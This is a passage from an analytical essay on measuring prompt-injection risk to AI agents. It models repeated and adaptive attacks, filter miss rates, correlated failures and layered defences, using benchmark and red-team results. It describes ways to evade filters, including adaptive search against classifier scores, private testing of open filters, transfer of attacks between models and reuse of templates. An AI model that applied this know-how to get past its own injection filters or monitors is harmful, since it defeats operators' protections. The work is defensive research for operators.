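In the earlier example, an attacker who sent 50 malicious emails had a 39.5% chance of at least one success. If all 50 emails are identical, the filter in effect makes only one decision. In the 20% of cases where it lets the email through, the agent has 50 chances to obey, each with a probability of 5%. If its responses are independent, the probability that it obeys at least once is 92.3%. The attacker's overall chance is therefore 18.5%. Sending 50 different emails would bring it closer to 39.5%, so the attacker benefits from varying the text.

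### Why unequal targets flatten the curve

Attempts can be correlated even if the attacker never repeats an injection, because targets differ. A target here is one agent doing one kind of task, known as a scenario in benchmarks.

Suppose nine of ten agents never obey an injection and the tenth obeys half of them. The average success rate is 5% per attempt. Putting that average into the formula gives a 40% chance of success within ten attempts and 99.4% within 100. But an attacker who picks one agent at random and keeps trying it has only about a 10% chance of success, however many attempts follow, because only one of the ten agents is vulnerable.

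The same thing happens in less extreme cases. Once an agent is almost certain to be compromised within k attempts, making it weaker adds almost nothing to the attacker's chance of success, while making another agent stronger can still reduce that chance a lot. When k is at least 2, 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over unequal values of p is lower than its value at the average p.

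The true figure also can't be lower than p, since k attempts are at least as likely to succeed as one. If the attacker doesn't learn from failures, the chance of success for the 50 emails, where p is 1%, is between 1% and 39.5%. Only data on repeated attempts can narrow that range.

These limits apply to an average over targets. Ten attempts on the one weak agent have a 99.9% chance of at least one success, so the average of 10% would badly mislead its operator.

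### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model is a standard way to describe such differences. Each target has its own success rate p, which stays the same across attempts. The rates vary between targets according to a beta distribution, a distribution over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two attempts on the same target is 1 / (a + b + 1). Targets therefore differ a lot when a and b are small.

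The probability that all k attempts on a randomly chosen target fail is

[b × (b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)] / [(a + b) × (a + b + 1) × … × (a + b + k − 1)].

When a = 1, this simplifies to b / (b + k), and the probability of at least one success is k / (b + k).

The model also explains why the curve flattens. Each failure makes it more likely that the attacker is facing one of the harder targets, though the target itself has not changed. With a = 1 and b = 20.3, the first attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time. After ten failures, the next attempt has a 3.2% chance of success, and after 100 failures it has a 0.8% chance.

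In Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table compares these figures with the predictions of three statistical models, in percent. The last column assumes that attacks never succeed on 37% of targets and that each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success.

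| Attempts | Reported | Independent | Beta-binomial (a = 1, b = 20.3) | Some targets never fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 99.2 | 83.1 | 63.0 |
| 1,000 | – | 100 | 98.0 | 63.0 |

Assuming that attempts are independent is a fair approximation at ten attempts and a very poor one at 100. The beta-binomial model fits at ten and overshoots at 100, though it is still much more accurate than assuming independence. It implies a correlation of only 0.045 between any two attempts, so even a weak correlation can make a long series of attempts behave very differently from independent ones.

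Changing a and b doesn't solve the problem, because a beta-binomial that matches the figures at one and 100 attempts gives about 27.5% at ten, which is too low. The model in the last column fits all three figures well, but with only three data points that could be luck. At 1,000 attempts, it still gives 63%, while the beta-binomial fitted to the figure at 100 gives about 84%. Both models match the measurements at one and 100 attempts, so those measurements don't determine how often a more persistent attacker would succeed.

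The 63% is not a reliable estimate of the risk from malicious emails and web pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 covers one test of indirect injections alone and another that adds jailbreaks and direct injections, where the user is the attacker. Anthropic reports a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts in its later system card for Opus 4.6, counting only indirect injections and using corrected grading. The 63% therefore probably includes direct attacks, though the grading corrections may explain part of the gap.

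The other reason concerns how the attempts were chosen. Anthropic says that Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, but not how it drew the ten or 100 attempts from them. If each attempt uses a new attack picked at random, only differences between targets flatten the curve, but if the attacker repeats one attack 100 times, differences between attacks flatten it too. A buyer who doesn't know which procedure produced a figure can't tell which kind of attacker it applies to.

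### What repeated attempts achieve in tests

Newer results come from a successor benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. It contains 1,130 injections, all indirect, in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt and within 15. The last column shows what the 15-attempt figure would be if attempts were independent, calculated from the one-attempt figure. All figures are percentages.

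| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 | 37.6 |

These are again rates for the whole agent, not miss rates of a filter. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested other models through their public services, which may include safeguards.

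For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reported rate is little more than half of what we would expect if attempts were independent. A beta-binomial fitted to both of the model's reported figures has a correlation of about 0.17, almost four times the value for Opus 4.5 in the older benchmark. The figures for Opus 5 are too coarsely rounded to support a similar conclusion. A rate reported as 0.2% could be between 0.15% and 0.25%, which would give between 2.2% and 3.7% if attempts were independent. The reported 2.0% is barely below that range.

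Correlations of this size would make the attacker with 50 emails and a 1% chance per attempt much less likely to succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 39.5%. With the same average success rate, a beta-binomial model gives about 23% for a correlation of 0.045 and about 11% for 0.17. Neither correlation was measured on email, so these numbers show only how sensitive the result is to correlation.

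Anthropic's tests with automated attackers and professional testers show the clustering more directly, because Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios where at least one attempt did. The table compares the share of scenarios with the share expected if all scenarios were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent. The last three columns are percentages for models that reasoned at length before acting.

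| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8 | 78.6 | 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 9.7 | 57.1 | 100 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03 | 57.5 | 100 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, with probes | 200 | 2.09 | 37.5 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
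| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 200 | 0.18 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 200 | 0.54 | 7.1 | 66.1 |
| Opus 5, browsing | 10 | 3.70 | 8.5 | 31.4 |

(For Opus 4.6, the third column is the success rate of an attacker who gets only one attempt.)

The observed share is far below the prediction in every row. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and 0.54% across all 14. At 7.5%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 54%, compared with 5% at the average rate. The 54% estimate would apply to a team whose agent resembles that scenario, but the risk would be much lower than 5% for an agent that resembles any of the others.

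The table also shows that a filter can look more effective against a single attempt than against a persistent attacker. With Opus 4.8 in coding, probes removed 70% of the successful attempts but only 35% of the broken scenarios. With Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, the safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt by 45% and the success rate within 200 attempts by 27%. A persistent attacker needs only one attack to get through, so a filter lowers the number of broken scenarios only where it stops every attack that the agent would have obeyed.

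For Opus 4.8 in a graphical interface, probes reduced the share of successful attempts, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14. A difference of one scenario could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that the probes protected any whole scenario from an attacker with 200 attempts.

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks, including prompt injection. According to iAfrica, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

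Converting a figure for 15 attempts into a rate for one attempt requires knowing the correlation between attempts. The 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon would mean a single-attempt rate of about 0.16% if attempts were independent and 2.3% if they were perfectly correlated. For Nemotron, the range is 17% to 94%. A buyer who wants to apply these figures to a different number of attempts should therefore also ask for the single-attempt rate.

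### Where the correlation comes from

The best evidence on the causes comes from a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, and found that 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

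Participants could see the conversation and the agent's response, and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve with the same effort. The patterns are still informative about correlation.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with about 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts succeeding. If participants had spread these attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and each attempt had the same chance, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 13 did, or 35%. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, so uneven effort may explain some of this large gap.

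The number of successful attacks nevertheless rose roughly in line with the number of attempts for every model. This fits the earlier examples, because correlation affects how many different targets are compromised, not the expected number of successes. The count of successes can rise steadily even if attacks keep succeeding against the same few scenarios.

**Attacks that keep working.** Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again. A typical attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% chance of success, so an attack that had already worked on that model was at least 100 times as likely to succeed as an arbitrary one. An attacker who finds an attack that works can therefore expect it to work on many other agents that run the same model in similar conditions.

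However, the success was not guaranteed. A model's output is partly random, so even the same text in the same scenario does not produce perfectly correlated results. An operator who reruns a reported attack once and sees it fail can't conclude that the agent is safe.

The selected attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

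Running several models to avoid a shared failure would therefore protect a company least against attacks that work on the most robust model. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a more general weakness in how models follow instructions. Some of the transfer may also have occurred because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on the next.

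Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports a similar range for an earlier Gray Swan competition, where 15–50% of attacks transferred between models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts across 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Benchmarks built from these competitions favour attacks that transfer well, so a single benchmark attempt should succeed more often than a participant's average attempt.

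**Shared templates.** Different attacks may also be variations on one idea. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by text similarity and looked for groups that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks from one participant, all built on a single template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes. Three of the next four groups also came from one participant each.

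Most injections on web pages likewise come from the few dozen templates that Khodayari and colleagues found. A filter that recognises the common templates will catch nearly every injection encountered in ordinary browsing, but if it misses one of them, it will fail on many pages.

Test collections also repeat attacks. In each of Heimann and colleagues' two collections, for example, the 540 injected contracts contain only nine different attacks. If a filter misses one of the nine wherever it appears, its miss rate rises by 11 percentage points. Such a test therefore has fewer independent observations than inputs.

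### Many agents behind one filter

Correlation matters most for a company whose agents all use the same filter. Anthropic warns that a single injection in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. A shared filter makes this worse in one respect, because an injection that gets past it for one agent will usually get past it for the others.

Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious email to each of a company's 1,000 agents. As before, the filter misses 20% of injections, and the agents obey 5% of the ones it misses. The table shows three possibilities. In the first, the filter's decisions and the agents' responses are all independent. In the second, the filter makes the same decision for all copies, but the agents respond independently. In the third, the agents also all respond the same way.

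| What the agents have in common | Chance of any compromise | Agents compromised if it happens | Average per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | over 99.9% | about 10 | 10 |
| The filter's decision | 20% | about 50 | 10 |
| The filter's decision and the agents' response | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

Correlation makes incidents rarer but larger without changing the average, which is ten compromised agents per attack in every row. A company facing 50 such attacks a year should expect 500 compromised agents a year in each case. They would come from 50 incidents a year in the first row, ten a year in the second, and one every two years in the third.

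A company that runs the same model and software on every agent probably falls between the last two rows. Its agents process the email while working on different requests, which makes their responses vary. But the competition results suggest that an attack that works once is likely to work again, so the responses won't be independent.

Whether the company should prefer many small incidents or a few large ones depends on how the damage grows with the number of compromised agents. If each compromised agent causes the same loss, the expected loss is the same in all three rows. If investigating each incident has a large fixed cost, a few large incidents are better. But a simultaneous failure may overwhelm the people responding, or expose so much data that the company can't recover, and most companies would pay something to avoid that.

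Using different filters for different agents can limit the size of an incident. If half of the agents use one filter and half use another, and the two filters' errors are independent, the email has a 4% chance of passing both, compared with a 20% chance of passing a single shared filter. The chance that it passes at least one rises to 36%. The expected number of compromised agents is still ten, so splitting the agents reduces the risk of a company-wide failure but not the average damage. Using two filters also doubles the work of testing and updating them, and the benefit shrinks if both have the same weakness.

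Shared filters produce false alarms in batches as well. If the filter wrongly flags a newsletter that goes to every employee, it raises 1,000 alarms in one morning. The average false-positive rate doesn't reflect such spikes, and a review team sized for the average number of alarms may be far too small to handle them. Grouping identical inputs would reduce the 1,000 alarms to one decision, but a reviewer who wrongly approved an injection would then release it to every agent at once.

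Correlation also makes a company's own record less informative. With 50 attacks a year and a 1% chance that each one compromises every agent, the company has a 61% chance of a year without an incident. Its managers could conclude that the filter works, although the expected number of compromised agents is still 500 a year. If failures were independent, the same expected number would produce incidents almost every week, and the company would soon know it had a problem.

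## What do test results show about an attacker who adapts?

A miss rate measured on static attacks is close to a best case for the defender, because the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to get past that particular filter. An attacker who is targeting the filter can change the text after every failure. The formula for the chance of success within k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding. If the attacker learns from failures, that chance rises from one attempt to the next.

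Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. The probability of at least one success within k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k).

If an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure teaches them enough to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, they have a 43% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 90% chance within 20. At a constant 1% per attempt, those figures would be 9.6% and 18.2%. Differences between targets have the opposite effect, as the previous section explained, because a run of failures suggests that the target is hard to attack. Only a test with an attacker who learns can show which effect is stronger.

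### Searching for text that the filter passes

An attacker can word the same request in many ways, try several versions on the filter, and revise the ones that came closest to passing. This is faster if the attacker can see a numerical score, which shows which of two flagged versions came closer. The attacker may instead learn only whether each version was flagged, and someone who emails a stranger's agent may not learn even that.

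The worst case is an attacker who can write injections that the filter scores just like harmless inputs. The detection rate then falls to the false-positive rate, so a filter that flags 1% of harmless inputs misses 99% of injections. In the earlier example of 50 malicious emails, the attacker would have a 92% chance of at least one success, about the same as with no filter. Few attackers will reach that limit, because the injection must also work on the agent, which may ignore wording that the filter passes.

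### Four filters under an adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much adaptation raises attackers' success rate. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Among other defences, they tested three open classifiers (Protect AI, Prompt Guard and PIGuard) and Google's commercial filter Model Armor on 80 AgentDojo test cases. An automated search revised each injection up to 800 times, receiving the filter's score and flag after each attempt.

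The table gives results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. All columns except the number of attempts are percentages. The static attack is a fixed template from AgentDojo.

| Filter | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
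| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |

The adaptive column gives the share of test cases in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded, so it isn't a success rate per attempt. The median excludes cases where the search never succeeded. The first three filters in the table mainly made the attacker work somewhat longer.

PIGuard stopped the static attack every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 71% of cases. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four filters, but the agent completed only 39% of users' tasks with it, compared with 74% without a filter. This fits Liu's finding that PIGuard flags many harmless tool outputs. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of this resistance would remain at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate. Frequent flagging doesn't guarantee resistance either, since the agent completed just as few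 tasks with Protect AI, which stopped far fewer attacks.

A low static success rate can also hide a weakness in the agent's model. With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no filter. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a filter, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI. The increase from 75% to 81% probably reflects chance and a slightly different set of test cases, but there is no sign that Protect AI helped.

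According to Nasr and colleagues, a stricter filter would not solve the problem because many of the successful injections looked like routine workplace instructions when read out of context. They were not obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user's request. A filter that flagged them would also flag many genuine instructions, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other kinds of defence in the study.

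Human testers also succeeded, with less information. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know whether a defence was in place. They produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting and hundreds across all the filters.

For five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with the filter and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each challenge and how much they had practised. But there is no sign that the filter hindered the attackers.

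The study also compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The search succeeded in 69% of them. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

Automated attackers have since improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports on a model that the company trained to attack its other models. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition environment from Dziemian and colleagues' study. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. This reverses the earlier result from Nasr and colleagues, although their study pooled the efforts of hundreds of people, which favoured the humans.

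Training a model on such attacks can make it much more resistant to them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. However, the test resembles the training, which is also a weakness of PIGuard's score on BIPIA. In the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, single attempts on the same model succeeded 3.1% of the time. Those attacks were indirect and came from human testers, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the lower one doesn't apply to every attacker.

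Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, found an even larger difference between attackers on identical test cases. They attacked Luna and Terra, two less capable models in the GPT-5.6 family, on 560 test cases with ten attempts each. The attacker could see only the models' output. Attackers trained with two earlier methods never succeeded. An open model with just 4 billion parameters, trained with the team's new method, achieved these success rates, in percent.

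| Target | Earlier methods, ten attempts | New method, one attempt | New method, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 69.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 18.3 | 45.0 |

These targets had no separate filter, so the rates correspond to s, the share of injections that the agent obeys. They are far above the 5% used in the earlier examples. If a filter missed 20% of such injections and the agent obeyed 18.3% of those, the risk per attempt would be 3.7% instead of 1%.

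Less evidence exists on how newer filters perform against trained attackers, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Across four models, the original safeguards cut the attack success rate by 5% to 22%, and the improved ones cut it by 80% to 86%. A developer can therefore make large gains against a given attacker, though this attacker mostly combined known techniques.

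Anthropic's probes produced less consistent gains in the coding and computer use tests reported in the later system card for Claude Opus 5. Across four models that reasoned at length before acting, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts by between 9% and 71%. The largest reduction was for Claude Sonnet 5 in coding, from 0.31% to 0.09%, and the smallest was for Claude Mythos 5 in coding, from 0.45% to 0.41%. If the runs with and without probes are comparable, the probes failed to stop between 29% and 91% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

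In Kale and Vishwanath's static test, by contrast, standard probes at their default threshold had a median catch rate of 100% across six models, counting only attacks that had fooled the agent. That test used different probes and different models, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap. The attacker in Anthropic's coding test had practised on the same scenarios, but with earlier models. An attacker trained directly against the newest models and their probes could do better.

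### How much access does a real attacker have?

A common objection to these tests is that they give the attacker too many advantages. Anthropic describes its own tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker optimises against the exact scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and each extra attempt makes them more likely to be noticed.

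Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a powerful attacker because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. Operators also care about the effort required, since most attackers will give up on a target that takes too much.

In these tests, a low limit on attempts would have substantially reduced the attacker's success rate. Half of the successful searches against Prompt Guard needed more than 21 attempts, so an attacker stopped after 21 would have succeeded in about 47% of cases instead of 94%. With PIGuard, a limit of 46 attempts would have reduced success from 71% to about 36%. A limit of several hundred would hardly have affected the results, because most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

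Detection of repeated attempts can help even more. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure there is a probability d that the operator notices and shuts the attacker out. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

When p is 1%, an attacker who is never noticed will eventually succeed. If the operator notices 1% of failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success drops to 50%, and if the operator notices 10%, it drops to 9%. Few other measures would reduce the risk as much without changing the filter or the model.

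However, reviewers may struggle to notice even one failed attack in ten, because they could easily overlook a few among hundreds of false alarms. Grouping alarms by sender would help, until the attacker starts using many addresses. An attacker who plants text on web pages doesn't have to contact the company.

An attacker can also do most of the search for a working injection away from the target system. Anyone can download an open filter such as PIGuard and test injections against it privately, with full access to its scores. The operator then sees only the finished attack. This is harder with a closed filter, though an attacker may be able to buy access to the same product.

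The agent itself is harder to copy, but an approximate copy can be enough. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in its office before attacking the real one. The attacks then achieved all three goals on the real machine, including cancelling another customer's order. The simulation closely matched the real system and showed the agent's tool calls, whereas an outsider would usually have a poorer copy.

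Attacks can also transfer without any practice on the target. Yin and colleagues tested the attacker they had trained against Terra on six models that it had never trained against. It succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases on one of them, GPT-6 Luna, and 35.5% on another, Muse Spark 1.2. Further training against Muse Spark raised the success rate on that model to 82.3%.

Knowing how the defence worked had a smaller effect in one of Nasr and colleagues' tests. The defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping a defence secret may therefore help a little, but an operator shouldn't depend on it.

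The critics are right that these success rates overstate the risk from a typical attacker. Most injections on web pages come from a few dozen templates, and nobody revises them for a particular agent. A filter's miss rate on a fixed set of similar text is a reasonable estimate of the risk from these injections, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. The adaptive results are a better guide to the risk from an attacker who has chosen a target and has time to prepare.

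### What can zero successes prove?

Some recent tests have found no successful attacks. The true success rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest plausible rate.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, we look for the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

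(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which earlier sections used to estimate prevalence and false-positive rates. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower.

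The result depends heavily on what counts as an independent attempt. If a tester runs the same attack ten times in the same scenario and it always fails, the last nine runs may add very little information. The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would be as informative as the test. A common approximation from survey statistics, for n attempts in groups of m with a correlation of ρ (rho) within each group, is

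effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With no correlation, this is n. With perfect correlation, it is n/m, the number of groups.

### Opus 5 in the browser

In the browser test of Claude Opus 5 mentioned earlier, Anthropic allowed ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios. None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded with auto mode, a set of safeguards that checks both incoming content and the agent's actions. If each scenario counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. If a company ran 1,000 agents, each in a different setting, such an attacker could therefore still succeed against up to 23 of them.

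The test is too small to support The Decoder's headline suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem. It is also too small to show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both use auto mode, although one attempt on Opus 4.8 succeeded. If an attacker could succeed in 1 of every 129 scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still have no successes 37% of the time. The evidence that Opus 5 is more robust comes from the runs without safeguards, where attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios for Opus 5 and 81 for Opus 4.8.

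Anthropic probably didn't adapt the attacks in this evaluation to Opus 5, although it calls the evaluation adaptive. The number of scenarios and the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 without safeguards match that model's system card, so Anthropic probably reused the attacks developed against Opus 4.7. If so, the 2.3% limit applies to attacks written for an older model, and an attacker who worked on Opus 5 directly could exceed it.

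### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of auto mode, a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces most requests for the user's approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models.

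The table shows how the upper limit for Opus 5 depends on the correlation between the ten runs of each scenario. The two middle correlations are the previous section's estimates from other benchmarks, because the correlation can't be estimated from a test with no successes.

| Correlation between runs | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all runs independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
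| 0.045 | 512 | 0.6% |
| 0.17 | 285 | 1.0% |
| 1 (only scenarios independent) | 72 | 4.1% |

The limit in the last row is ten times the limit in the first, though both are based on the same 720 failures. More runs of the same scenarios would hardly lower the limit in the last row. A tester would need about 3,000 different scenarios to bring it below 0.1%.

Another test in Anthropic's announcement suggests that the action checks alone don't explain the zero in the injection test. Testers working with the agent were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands and let 11% through. The model or the probes probably stopped many of the injection attacks before the agent proposed anything dangerous.

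Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that in August 2026 an outside researcher reported success against Opus 5 in auto mode in 10 of 15 runs. This doesn't contradict the commissioned test, because the rule of three applies only to attacks drawn from the same population as the test's. The 15 runs don't give a general success rate either, because they used attacks that the researcher chose to publish, but they show that a determined attacker can find an attack that the 72 scenarios did not include.

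In Yin and colleagues' results, the earlier attackers failed in all 560 test cases for Terra, which would put their rate of success within ten attempts below about 0.5%. That limit is correct for those attackers but can't be applied to a better one. The new attacker's rate on the same cases was 45%.

### Six thousand emails

Fernando Irarrázaval publicly invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. Apart from the model itself, its main protection was a short list of rules in its prompt. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026).

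If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt. If only the 2,000 or so participants were independent, the limit is 0.15%. Even 0.15% is impressive for an agent that anyone could email. This result is good evidence that casual attackers, who send whatever occurs to them, would rarely succeed against this agent.

But all 6,000 attempts had the same target, so they are weak evidence about other agents, even those running the same model. At the 0.5% success rate that Dziemian and colleagues found for the similar Claude Opus 4.5, 6,000 emails would have produced around 30 successes. The successes in that competition came from only about a third of the scenarios, so Irarrázaval's assistant may have been one of the hard targets.

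Participants also had little opportunity to adapt, because Irarrázaval had instructed the assistant not to answer emails without his approval. Most senders therefore learned almost nothing from a failure. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval says he thinks a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. He also attributes the result to the strength of the model and wants to repeat the challenge with weaker ones.

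Google suspended the assistant's account because it was receiving too many emails. Such a limit restricts repeated attempts, but it also lets an attacker disable the agent without a successful injection.

Opus 4.6 did much worse against an attacker who could adapt. VentureBeat reported that in the graphical-interface test described earlier, 200 attempts were enough to break 57.1% of scenarios, even with safeguards. The email challenge had 30 times as many attempts, and none succeeded. Willison takes the email challenge as a sign that training models to resist injections is working, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

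## Do several layers of defence multiply the protection?

Two filters that each miss 10% of injections will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent. A second filter often misses many of the same injections as the first, and then it adds much less protection.

### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of injections that get past both filters. If the filters have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, it is

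joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂)).

The first term is the share of injections that would pass both filters if they were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. When each filter misses 10% of injections, the first term is 1% and the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 4.5 percentage points, so 5.5% of injections pass both filters.

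The table shows other correlations for the same two filters. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 50 targeted emails succeeds if the agent obeys 5% of the injections that reach it.

| Correlation | Injections that pass both | Share of the first filter's misses that the second catches | Risk from 50 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% | 4.6% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% | 7.8% |
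| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 22.2% |

A buyer of a second filter needs the figures in the third column. A filter that catches 90% of all injections may catch fewer than half of those that the existing filter misses, so one that catches fewer injections overall but has different weaknesses could be the better purchase.

### Why filters miss the same injections

Filters that learn from similar examples tend to learn the same shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple word-count filter on the same data as their probes. With the standard data, the word-count filter flagged 81% of the harmless look-alikes in familiar applications, and the probe flagged 98%. With matched negatives, they flagged 4% and 11%. The two filters work very differently, but the change in training data reduced both filters' errors. These errors are false alarms, though shared training data could plausibly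 produce shared misses too.

In the extreme case, two products are the same filter, as with InjecGuard and PIGuard, so running both adds no protection.

Misses can also overlap because some injections are harder for every filter to catch. Suppose two filters each miss 2% of the injections in emails and 82% of those in PDFs, and that 90% of injections arrive by email. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within emails and within PDFs, 6.8% of all injections pass both filters, almost all of them in PDFs. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 1%.

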